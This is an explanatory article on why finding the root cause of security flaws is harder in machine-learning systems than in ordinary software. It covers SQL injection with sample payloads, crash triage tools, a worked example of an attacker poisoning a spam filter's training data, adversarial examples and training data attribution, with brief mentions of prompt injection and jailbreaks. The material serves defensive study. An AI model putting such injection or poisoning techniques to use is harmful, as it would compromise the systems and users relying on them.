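# Why the root cause of a vulnerability is harder to find in AI systems than in ordinary software

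## What a root cause is and how it is found in ordinary software

In computer security, root cause analysis means tracing a reported failure back to whatever in the system made it possible, so that engineers can change that instead of fixing each instance of the failure. For ordinary programs this is an established practice, supported by debuggers, public catalogues of flaws and decades of experience. Since at least 2020, security researchers have argued that the practice carries over poorly to systems built on machine learning, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They point out that training, rather than a programmer, produces such a system's behaviour, and that a language model receives its developer's instructions as text, mixed in with everybody else's text. Whether these facts make a cause harder to find, or only harder to repair, depends on what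 one means by a cause, which is easiest to settle by looking at an old, well-understood bug.

### One login form

A website asks for a name and a password. The program behind it pastes both into a query in SQL, the language in which programs query databases:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '[name]' AND password = '[password]'
```

If the database returns a matching row, the program lets the visitor in. (A real site would store passwords in scrambled form, which changes nothing here.) Now somebody types `admin' --` as the name and `x` as the password. The database receives this:

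```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' --' AND password = 'x'
```

The visitor's quotation mark closes the name early. In standard SQL, two hyphens begin a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and the visitor logs in as the administrator.

The standard definition of a vulnerability comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes it as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. On the login page, the policy is that nobody enters without the right password, whether or not anyone wrote that down, and the vulnerability is that typed text can rewrite the query. The definition does not mention code, and a vulnerability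 can come from a software defect but also from configuration, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems or changes in the environment.

The string `admin' --` is the trigger, the input that sets off the failure. The root cause is the part of a system, or of the process that made it, that could be changed to remove the failure and others like it without affecting the rest of the system's behaviour. Here, it is the line of code that pastes the input into the SQL query.

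Two public catalogues cover such flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability in one product or set of products, typically by version, as in "3.2.9 and earlier". A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a type of weakness, and analysts use it to record a vulnerability's root cause. If a company sold the login form as part of a product, the flaw would get its own CVE number, and its record would cite CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, as do the records for thousands of unrelated products with the same weakness. The CVE programme issued its first numbers in 1999, and Spring and colleagues counted about 140,000 entries by August 2020. Many vulnerabilities never get a CVE number, such as wrong file permissions on a single company's server, and people still dispute whether a flaw in a trained model should get one.

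### From the report to the regression test

Suppose a customer reports that he got into the administrator's account with a sixty-character string he had copied from a forum. An engineer first reproduces the failure by entering the same string on a test copy of the site. She then shortens the string by deleting a few characters at a time, putting them back if it stops working. Most of the string turns out to be padding. `admin' --` is enough to get in, but it fails without the quotation mark. A quotation mark alone doesn't get her in, but it makes the database return a syntax error. This is her most useful finding so far, because it ties the failure to a single character and gives her a reason to look for a place where that character has a meaning.

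The next step, localisation, narrows the failure down to the component, text or data responsible for it. She records what each stage of the program passes to the next. The browser sends the quotation mark and the web server forwards it unchanged, still as ordinary data. The next line of the program joins it to the query, where it becomes a piece of SQL. That line explains the failure, because the database receives a single string and parses all of it by one grammar, with nothing to mark which characters came from the developer and which from the visitor. Engineers call this in-band signalling, which means sending commands through the same channel as the data they govern.

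She repairs the code with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a template with placeholders, `WHERE name = ? AND password = ?`, and supplies the two typed values separately. The database works out the structure of the command from the template alone, so it treats a quotation mark inside a value as one more character to compare with the names on file. The command now has a channel that the visitor's data cannot reach, which is called out-of-band control. Last, she writes a regression test, a small program that submits `admin' --`, checks that the login is refused, and runs again whenever anyone changes the code. She also adds a check that a customer called O'Brien can log in, because the old form had always rejected him with that same syntax error.

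### The counterfactual test

The pasting line, the quotation mark, SQL's comment syntax and the visitor are all causes in the everyday sense, since removing any one of them would have prevented this particular break-in. The pasting line is the root cause because it also passes a stricter test, which is that changing it eliminates both this failure and related ones while everything else still works. Four changes the engineer might have made give quite different results under this test.

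| Change | The reported string | Its relatives | Legitimate logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject names that contain `--` | Stopped | `admin' OR '1'='1` still gets in | Nearly all work as before |
| Delete every quotation mark | Stopped | Mostly stopped; on some databases a backslash does similar work | O'Brien still cannot log in |
| Take the form offline | Stopped | Stopped | Nobody can log in |
| Use a parameterised query | Stopped | Stopped | All work, O'Brien's included |

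The related input in the top row contains no hyphens. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition is true for the administrator's row whatever the password is. Banning hyphens would therefore have removed one trigger but left the vulnerability in place. Security practitioners call such a measure a mitigation, which makes a vulnerability rarer or less harmful, as opposed to remediation, which removes it.

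Whoever applies the test must decide which other failures count as related. If the same company builds queries by pasting in user input on forty other pages, including the search page, repairing the login line leaves the search box open to attack. If an attack through the search box counts as the same failure, the root cause is the habit of pasting input into queries, and the change that passes the test is a shared query function or a rule that rejects pasted queries at code review. If it doesn't count, the root cause is the login line. Both answers are legitimate, but a root cause claim is incomplete until someone lists which failures would go away with the cause. That list is much harder to write for a system whose possible inputs include any text in any language.

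### Ordinary software is not always this tidy

The login form is an easy case. Spring and colleagues sort vulnerable products into four levels of abstraction, and a bad line of code is the root cause at only one of them, implementation. A configuration flaw may arise because an administrator made a Linux machine's `/bin` directory writable by everyone. The software itself has no flaw, so reading its source code won't reveal the problem. When a protocol is flawed, as researchers found with Bluetooth and TLS (which encrypts web traffic), every correct implementation inherits the flaw. An algorithm can also be flawed. For example, researchers found that MD5, a function for fingerprinting files, can give two different files the same fingerprint.

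Other bugs make the procedure fail at an earlier stage. A race condition appears only when two operations overlap in time in a particular way, so the same input may fail one day and work the next, and the engineer cannot reproduce the failure reliably. In an injection bug, a customer name that contains a fragment of SQL may sit harmlessly in the database until a monthly billing job inserts it into another query, and the line that fails is then far from the page that accepted the name.

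*AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, 2020) measured how long it takes to find the root cause of a crash when the search goes reasonably well. Its running example is a bug in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby programming language. Two lines of Ruby trigger the bug. One redefines an error type as a text string, and the other calls a function that does not exist. The interpreter tries to raise the error, creates a string instead, and passes it to code written to handle an error object. That code treats the string's length, 32, as a memory address, tries to read from it, and crashes.

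The bug is hard to trace because almost all the code along this path behaves correctly. The crash occurs in a helper function. Tools that detect illegal memory access report nothing before the crash, and following the bad value backwards leads only to the creation of a valid string. An expert needed several days to identify the fault. The developers fixed it by adding a missing type check.

The tool, also called AURORA, automates a comparison that an engineer might make by hand. Starting from one crashing input, a fuzzer (a program that mutates inputs roughly at random) produces many near-copies, only some of which crash the program. AURORA runs them all, records the values that each machine instruction writes, and tries around 1,000 simple true-or-false conditions per instruction, looking for one that separates the crashing runs from the non-crashing ones. Each condition gets a score of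 2 × |θ − 0.5|, where θ is the average of the share of crashing runs and the share of non-crashing runs that the condition classifies correctly.

In a worked example, a register holds 8 and 15 in two crashing runs and roughly 4.19 million in two harmless ones. The condition "less than 8" is true in neither crashing run, so θ is 0.5 and the score is 0. "Less than 15" is true in one crashing run, so θ is 0.75 and the score is 0.5. "Less than" the smaller harmless value separates the crashing runs from the harmless ones perfectly and scores 1. AURORA discards conditions that score below 0.9 and sorts the rest by score. It breaks ties by ranking conditions that become true earlier higher, on the reasoning that the earliest reliable difference lies closest to the root cause.

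Blazytko and colleagues tried this on 25 faults in programs such as Python, Perl, Bash and PHP, and treated the developers' repair as the correct answer where one existed. For 16 of the 24 faults they could score, an analyst reading down the tool's list would reach the location of the repair in fewer than ten lines of source code, and for eight of those it was the first line. The worst case took 141 lines and the next worst 28. A longer gap between cause and crash did not always mean a longer search. In `screen`, a terminal program, as many as 28 million instructions ran between the two, and the analyst would have needed to read 16 lines. In the 141-line case, a type confusion in Python, the gap never exceeded 800 instructions, but the search was long because 43 of the tool's top 50 conditions were unrelated to the bug. A race condition, also in Python, took 13 lines.

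The researchers left the 25th fault, a crash in the assembler NASM, out of the scoring because it had no unique root cause. NASM's developers had fixed it with a major rewrite that changed 500 lines across 20 files. So even ordinary software does not always contain a small part that passes the counterfactual test.

These results probably make the baseline look better than it is. The researchers picked bugs that came with a crashing file and a developer's fix, so somebody had already reproduced every one and fixed nearly all of them. They also switched off the operating system's randomisation of memory addresses to keep runs repeatable. Crashes are also easy to recognise, whereas the login form never crashes. It lets the wrong person in, and nobody can sort its runs into failures and successes without knowing the policy. Later work has extended the tooling without changing this picture much.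 *KernelRCA* (2026) describes a system that diagnosed 54 real memory corruptions in the Linux kernel. It also describes a user study in which the system's reports helped analysts understand and fix bugs.

Even in the hard cases, an engineer can interpret the program's intermediate states. She can halt mruby at an instruction, see the number 32 in a register, and know that the register should have held an address.

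### What is different about a trained model

A neural network is a program that turns its input into numbers and puts them through many layers of arithmetic, largely multiplication and addition, to produce an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which together determine what the network does with an input. A large language model has billions of them. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. Training feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the wanted one, shifts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to adapt a network that already works, for instance so that it answers questions helpfully or refuses dangerous requests. An engineer can read the ordinary code that does the arithmetic, but that code would be the same whether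 the network behaved well or badly.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. The surrounding program picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. All the text the model receives at one time, whoever wrote it, makes up its context window. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, usually comes first. The user's text follows, along with any web pages, emails or documents that the application has fetched.

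A shop's support assistant might reveal one customer's order to another even though its system prompt forbids this. By CERT/CC's definition, this would be a vulnerability, like the one in the login form, and the message that set it off would be the trigger. But the engineer who gets the report would have an awkward set of possible root causes to investigate. The system prompt may be badly worded, or the fine-tuning may have included too few examples of refusing. Some text in the context window may have read like permission. Or perhaps the application should never have given the assistant access to other customers' orders.

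The claim that AI makes her job harder can be set out as an argument:

1. To find a root cause, an engineer needs a part of the system that she can change separately and that passes the counterfactual test.
2. Training spreads behaviour over weights that many behaviours share, and leaves no such part in a form that people can read.
3. A language model takes its instructions in-band, so the text present at run time is a further candidate for the cause, and it is the same kind of thing as the data.
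4. Therefore the cause of a reported flaw is harder to find than it is in ordinary software.

The argument depends on the qualifier "in a form that people can read". A part that passes the test might exist in the weights without anyone being able to recognise it, and then the remedy would be better instruments. AURORA works on compiled programs, which are also hard to read, and gets its results by comparing runs. The argument therefore supports the claim that root causes in AI systems are harder to find with current tools, not that they are impossible to find. The NASM crash also weakens the argument, because it shows that hand-written code sometimes lacks a separable part too, so the two kinds of system differ only in the degree and frequency of the problem.

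In-band control alone does not make a root cause hard to find, either. The login form had it, and the engineer still found the cause. SQL has a written grammar with an exact rule for when a quotation mark ends a name, so she could say precisely how data had turned into a command, and the database offered a separate channel for the repair. No such rule exists for when a language model will treat a sentence as an instruction. In-band control therefore becomes a serious obstacle to diagnosis only in combination with unreadable weights. Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, is the flaw that involves both.

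The argument also doesn't cover ordinary software flaws in AI products. Spring and colleagues mention a buffer overflow (CVE-2018-10055) in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and they see no difficulty in handling such flaws in the usual way.

### Who has argued this

The best-known early statement of the problem is *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It starts from the familiar case in which a programmer corrects an oversight with "a relatively simple and localized change to the code". Machine-learning models are shaped by data instead, Lohn and Hoffman write, so there is rarely a localised programming error to correct, and the vulnerabilities are "often harder to identify precisely". Their argument concerns training and does not involve in-band control. It predates ChatGPT by eight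 months and draws on examples such as image classifiers and face recognition.

Most of Lohn and Hoffman's evidence, however, concerns repairing a flaw rather than finding its cause. They describe a competition to harden image classifiers against subtle noise that makes them mislabel pictures. The winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images, its accuracy dropped from 79 to 62 percent, and the noise still fooled it more than half the time. They also recount that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 and could have corrected the dataset and retrained the model, but judged the bug not critical enough to justify an estimated $4.6 million. The engineers evidently knew what to change, and the obstacle was the cost. Lohn and Hoffman grant that conventional computing has exceptions too, and cite Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware for which the fixes came slowly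 and slowed computers down. There too, finding the cause and removing it were separate problems. The same caution applies to the claim in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) that AI systems often contain "unpatchable bugs", because a bug can be well understood and still be unpatchable.

Two years before the Georgetown brief, Spring and colleagues conducted a thought experiment in which flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They classed weaknesses in learning algorithms as algorithm-level flaws, like those in MD5. This classification partly answers where the cause lies. If the learning method is at fault, searching one model for a defect is a bit like searching one program for the reason MD5 fails.

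According to CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, the operation of AI systems is often opaque "even to the developers who created them". An analyst can see inputs and outputs but may be unable to observe or interpret what happens in between. CERT/CC adds that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean for such a system. The list of challenges in that document began as a study, in 2014 and 2015, of internet-connected household and industrial devices, and CERT/CC now regards the challenges as general ones that affect different kinds of systems in different ways. A web service on somebody else's servers is also opaque to an outside analyst, but a neural network remains opaque even to an owner who can inspect its internals.

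*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues that an AI's decisions are hard to explain and validate because an algorithm infers the decision logic from data instead of a programmer writing it. On that account, a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its own restrictions, exploits a corner case or a mistaken correlation in the inferred logic. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) adds that AI behavior is hard to reproduce, because outputs can change with new data or algorithmic adjustments, while traditional systems have "static and predictable outputs". This overstates the contrast, since race conditions make ordinary software unpredictable too, but the difficulty is real for a model that its vendor keeps updating.

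In networking, the control plane carries commands and the data plane carries content. Cisco observes in a blog post that AI systems generally don't keep the two separate, a condition known as in-band control. In Cisco's view, this complicates both identifying and mitigating weaknesses.

CERT/CC can now receive such cases through FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate ordinary software vulnerabilities. Experts at CERT/CC review each report and, if it warrants disclosure, arrange this with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Someone then has to work out which of them has the component that needs to change.

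## How training turns data into program logic

A programmer who writes a bad line of code can find it later, because the program still contains it. Training produces weights instead of lines of code. Whether an engineer can trace a fault to particular weights, or to the data behind them, depends on how training examples change the weights.

### What one training step does

The training program expresses the model's error on each example as a number called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Each weight moves a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

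```
w_j  ←  w_j − η × Σ_i ∂L_i/∂w_j
```

Here w_j is one weight, L_i is the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The sum runs over a batch of examples. A full-batch step uses the whole training set, while large models are trained in many steps on small batches. In both cases, a finished weight equals its starting value plus the sum of its updates. Every example with a nonzero gradient contributed to that sum, but the weight does not record the individual contributions.

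The entries also depend on one another. An example's gradient depends on all the weights at that moment, and therefore on every earlier example. The same email would have contributed a different amount earlier or later in training.

Each output, in turn, depends on many weights. Write f(x) for the model's output on some input x. A small step changes that output by approximately

```
Δf(x)  ≈  −η × Σ_i Σ_j (∂f(x)/∂w_j) × (∂L_i/∂w_j)
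```

The inner sum runs over all the weights. It can be large when example i and input x rely on the same weights, and then training on i shifts the output on x, even if a person would see no connection between the two. An engineer who edits a single weight by hand likewise changes every output that depends on it.

Lack of room may partly explain so much sharing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies the hypothesis of superposition, in which a network represents more features (patterns in its input, such as fur) than it has neurons (the units whose outputs one layer passes to the next). The paper's toy model compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. This works as long as few features are active at once, but the features overlap and slightly disturb one another. Researchers know the true features in a toy model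 and can measure the overlap exactly, but in a real network they have to rely on indirect measures.

### A filter with one weight

One of the smallest possible trained programs is a spam filter with a single weight, w, for the word "invoice". For a message that contains the word, the filter estimates the probability of spam as p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The weight starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The gradient of the usual loss is p − 1 for a spam message containing the word and p for a legitimate one, or −0.5 and +0.5 at the start. The first full-batch step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore adds 0.05 to w for each spam message containing the word and subtracts 0.05 for each legitimate one.

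Suppose the training set has 50 legitimate and 10 spam messages that mention an invoice. The weight becomes 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.0. Now suppose the messages that mention an invoice are instead 20 legitimate ones, 10 spam ones and 30 that an attacker has planted with the label "legitimate". The weight becomes 0.5 − 1.0 − 1.5, which is also −2.0.

The two programs are identical, and both give a message that mentions an invoice a 12 percent chance of being spam. In the first case, the company receives a lot of genuine invoices. In the second, someone has poisoned the data by planting messages, and without them the weight would be −0.5 and the estimate 38 percent. Inspecting the finished weight cannot show which history produced it.

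Further training doesn't separate the two filters, and both eventually settle at −1.61. The training program uses only each message's label and whether the word occurs in it, so it gets the same 60 entries from both training sets.

Deleting data and retraining doesn't identify the root cause on its own either. Removing the 30 planted messages changes the one-step result to −0.5, but so does removing 30 genuine invoices from the first training set. The first deletion repairs the filter and the second damages it, but an engineer needs provenance, the record of who supplied each message, to tell them apart.

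A large model retains far more information about its training than a single weight can. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, warn that disclosing even part of a model's weights risks exposing its training data. Still, very different data can produce similar behaviour in real networks. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. He trained a second network on only those pictures and labels, and it classified 91 percent of handwritten digits correctly. Someone who judged the second network by its behaviour would have wrongly concluded that its training set contained digits.

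### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) named this coupling the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input change, the weights on all the other inputs may change too. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, whether engineers retrain the model from scratch or let it adapt continuously.

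After the spam filter is trained until its weights stop changing, the weight for "invoice" is −1.61. Suppose we add a weight for "account", which occurs in exactly the same 60 messages, and train the filter again. Both weights settle at about −0.80. A message with both words gets the same estimate as before, but a message with only "invoice" now gets 31 percent instead of 17, even though the data for "invoice" has not changed.

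Sculley and colleagues were writing about the cost of maintaining such systems. The principle matters for diagnosis because the counterfactual test means changing one thing and checking that everything else still works. The amount of entanglement depends on the model and the data, so their claim that it makes isolating an improvement impossible is too strong. For example, a weight for a word that never appears alongside "invoice" would not affect the invoice weight.

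### Seven causes of one wrong weight

Suppose the right value for the filter's weight is −0.5, but training has produced −2.0, so invoice scams get through more easily. At least seven kinds of mistake could have caused this error. In every row below, a single training step takes the weight from zero to −2.0.

| Candidate cause | What happened | Spam and legitimate contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Of 35 legitimate and 25 spam messages, staff mislabelled 15 of the spam as legitimate | 0.5 − 2.5 |
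| Missing data | The company received 50 legitimate and 40 spam messages, but 30 of the spam never reached the training set | 0.5 − 2.5 |
| Planted data | An attacker added 30 messages labelled legitimate to 20 legitimate and 10 spam | 0.5 − 2.5 |
| Objective | With 20 legitimate and 10 spam, the loss counts each legitimate message two and a half times | 0.5 − 2.5 |
| Architecture | With 20 legitimate and 10 spam, "invoice" shares its weight with "meeting", which occurs in 30 other legitimate messages | 0.5 − 2.5 |
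| Tokeniser | With 20 legitimate and 10 spam, the program that cuts text into tokens turns "invoiced" into "invoice", which brings in 30 other legitimate messages | 0.5 − 2.5 |
| Optimiser | With 20 legitimate and 10 spam, someone set the learning rate to 0.4 | 2.0 − 4.0 |

An outsider who can only send invoice messages to the filter sees the same symptom in all seven cases, and the owner who looks up the weight sees the same number. Testing related inputs narrows the list. A shared weight would also affect messages about meetings, and a wrong learning rate would distort the weights of other words. But bad labels, missing spam and planted messages leave no other evidence in this filter. To tell them apart, the owner has to check the mail itself and any records she kept of where it came from and who labelled it.

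The mistake may also have an earlier cause. *Threat Modeling for AI* counts the validation process among the things that shape a model, and points out that someone who manipulates validation results can influence which training settings the developers choose, and through them the model. Such manipulation could have caused the wrong learning rate in the last row.

According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on an expert workshop, AI vulnerabilities generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. This makes them hard to predict before training has finished. If an organisation keeps retraining its model on new data, a vulnerability may also disappear before anyone has diagnosed it.

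### The objection that code is data too

Practically every computer in use keeps its programs in the same kind of memory as its data. Code is therefore data in ordinary software too, and one could object that turning data into program logic is nothing new. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) describes AI models as "mostly data with some code", since the weights come as a file of billions of numbers, but a compiled word processor is also a file of numbers.

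A Ruby script is data to the interpreter that runs it, but a person can still read one line, work out what it does, and change it while leaving the others as they were. A compiled program is harder to read, but it still consists of separate instructions, and its developers normally have the source code. For a trained model, the nearest thing to source code is the training data together with the training program, and a behaviour seldom corresponds to any one line of either. Security usually makes a clear distinction between a system's design and the data it handles. Training blurs that distinction, so Hall and colleagues find that the untrained model alone is not enough to analyse the properties of the trained one.

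Training doesn't always produce logic that is hard to read or change. The one-weight filter was trained, yet anyone can read its weight and set it to −0.5 by hand. The difficulty arises when many behaviours share many weights. Training adds up contributions from many examples in those shared weights, and for most behaviours the finished model has no part that people can currently read and change separately. Interpretability researchers are trying to find such parts.

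Source code doesn't record why a programmer pasted user input into a login form's query, but an engineer can repair the fault without knowing why, because she can change the line itself. Developers of a large model mostly repair it by changing the data or the training, so they need to know which part of the data or training produced the fault.

### Bugs in the model or features of the data

Researchers have argued for years about why classifiers fail on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, typically a photograph, with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a classifier to get it wrong. Earlier work tended to treat these errors as aberrations caused by flukes in the training sample or by the huge number of dimensions in an image. If those were the only causes, better training might remove the errors without affecting anything else.

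Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of a classifier's vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in its input comes from the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every input. The shape of a dog's ears is presumably robust. A faint texture that correlates with dogs may also be useful, but an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing. In their framework, a classifier adds up weighted features, and ordinary training favours useful ones whether or not they are robust.

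To test this, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a classifier trained on it in the usual way. They altered each photograph very slightly to push the classifier towards a randomly chosen class, then labelled the photograph with that class. A photograph that anyone would recognise as a deer might now be labelled "dog". When they trained a new network on these photographs alone, it classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

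In a harsher version, Ilyas and colleagues labeled every image as the next class in the list, so every deer carried the label "dog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real deer dogs and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7 percent. As a control, they built the same kind of set using a classifier they had trained to resist small perturbations. A network trained on that set did learn the shapes, scoring 5.8 percent on the true labels and 65.5 percent on the shifted ones. The ordinary perturbations must therefore have contained something that helps to classify real photographs.

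Another experiment changed the data but not the training method. To keep only robust features, the researchers took randomly chosen photographs and adjusted each one until the attack-resistant classifier represented it internally much as it represented some original photograph. They then gave the adjusted picture the original's label. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way classified 85.4 percent of normal test images correctly and 21.85 percent under attack, while one trained the same way on unaltered photographs got none right under attack. Under the counterfactual test, the data is a cause of the vulnerability but not the root cause, since most attacks still succeeded and ordinary accuracy fell by ten points.

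*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published six comments on the paper that August. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that no attempt to replicate the experiments failed, and that two of the people who replicated them were sceptical at first. The disagreement was about what the results meant.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes attacks that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different random starting weights. The attacks fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, versus 52.1 percent for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-data experiment with these perturbations, the network trained on that data scored 2.5 percent on correct labels. Such attacks exploit quirks in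 one set of weights, and it seems fair to call those quirks bugs.

Nakkiran also built a case in which the data had no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10 percent of the images. A simple classifier can do this while withstanding changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A large network was trained until it fitted 99.9 percent of its 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels. It then failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, although it had been robust after a single pass through the data. Either stopping training early or removing the label noise prevents the fault. This is the kind of interaction that the workshop report describes, and an engineer who found either fix could reasonably claim to have found the root cause.

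Wallace objected that the mislabelled-data experiment would have worked without any perturbations. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and trained a second network on those images, labelled with the first network's wrong answers. The second network still got 49.7 percent of the ordinary test images right. In his view, the labels leak what the first network has learned, and the original experiment is a special case of this. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh examined whether the perturbations might have contained visible features. He found a small effect in the version with random labels and no evidence of one with shifted labels.

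In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to Wallace that leaked knowledge can help the second network only if it consists of features that work on real images, as they had hypothesised. They accepted that Nakkiran's adversarial examples were bugs, and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features or that the dataset is solely responsible. The architecture may also matter, for instance, if only some architectures can learn the fragile features. But they argued that the vulnerability can't be blamed entirely on one part of the training method, such as the architecture or the optimiser, because the same parts yield a more robust network when the data change. They concluded that fixing bugs alone won't eliminate adversarial examples, which is a more modest claim than their original paper's title.

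Later researchers have mostly agreed that fragile features exist but disagreed about how much they explain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the features are useful for predicting labels on natural data and cannot be dismissed as overfitting. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the features lose most of their usefulness when a network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training, which suggests that the training objective is as much a cause as the data.

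Gorton and Lewis look for the cause inside the network. When features overlap, which is called superposition, an attacker can nudge many of them slightly and produce a large combined effect on another. In their toy models, more superposition made networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause and that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on the number of dimensions in what a network perceives. Its main objection to the feature account is that robust networks compress this whole space rather than just ignoring particular features.

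Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, come closest to settling the original dispute. They find that some adversarial examples exploit features and others exploit bugs. For each network under attack, they trained four more from different random starting weights and measured how much the attack changed the output of those four. A large change suggests that the attack altered features that all the networks use, while almost no change suggests a bug in the one network. Weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploited features. They also repeated the experiment on robust data with a different type of attack. Ordinary training on the altered pictures gave 2.0 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly to resist attacks. They found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained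 fragile features.

Fragile features may also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which attack-resistant networks do better than standard ones. An investigator of such an error would have less evidence because there is no perturbation to inspect.

The people in this dispute had the weights, the data and the training code, and their networks were small enough to retrain many times. They still disagree about the mechanism after seven years, which is good evidence that causes in trained networks are hard to identify. But they were trying to explain a weakness found in nearly all networks, which is more like asking why C programs corrupt memory than asking why one program crashed.

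Their work suggests a practical first test for a single failure, which is to train a few more copies from different random starting weights and see whether they fail on the same input. If they don't, the fault probably belongs to one set of weights. If they do, the engineer should suspect something the copies share, which still leaves the data, the objective, the architecture, the tokeniser and the optimiser. The test takes only a handful of extra training runs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but each copy of a large language model would cost about as much as the original.

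## Tracing a fault back to the training data

Suppose several retrained copies of a model all fail on the same input, and the engineer suspects the training data. She then has to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to the model's output, which is called training data attribution. She could do this by hand for a one-weight spam filter trained on 60 messages, but a large language model can be trained on trillions of tokens.

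### Resemblance and influence

"The model got this from that document" can mean either that the document resembles the output or that the output would have been different without the document. Suppose a coding assistant advises a user to switch off certificate checks when a download fails. A forum post may contain the assistant's exact words, but if thousands of other posts give the same advice, deleting this one would change nothing.

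*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines attribution in the second sense, by how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular example. This applies the counterfactual test to a single example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) likewise treats full retraining without the suspected examples as the ground truth and rejects overlapping wording as a measure of success.

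Matching text takes much less computation than retraining, though, and it works on enormous collections. The best-known tool is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works. OLMoTrace splits the model's output into tokens. At each token that begins a word, it looks up the longest run of tokens starting there that also appears word for word in the training data. It then trims the runs so that none ends in the middle of a word, and drops any run that lies inside a longer one. The lookups are fast because they use a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it. In one example, the matches for a short biography of Celine Dion include her birthplace and her win at the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest.

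A long match is good evidence that a model has recited somebody's private or copyrighted text, but it doesn't show that the model would have written anything different without that document. A missing match is even weaker evidence, because a change as small as renaming a variable interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

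### Leaving one example out

The direct way to measure influence is leave-one-out retraining. An engineer removes one example, retrains the model from scratch, and checks how much the output changes. Then she puts the example back and repeats the process with the next one.

For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, with documents averaging 1,000 tokens, this would take 260 million training runs. Even those might not be enough, because two runs on identical data differ slightly if the starting weights or the order of the examples differ, and the effect of one document can easily be smaller than that difference. She would have to repeat each deletion several times to distinguish the document's effect from this random variation.

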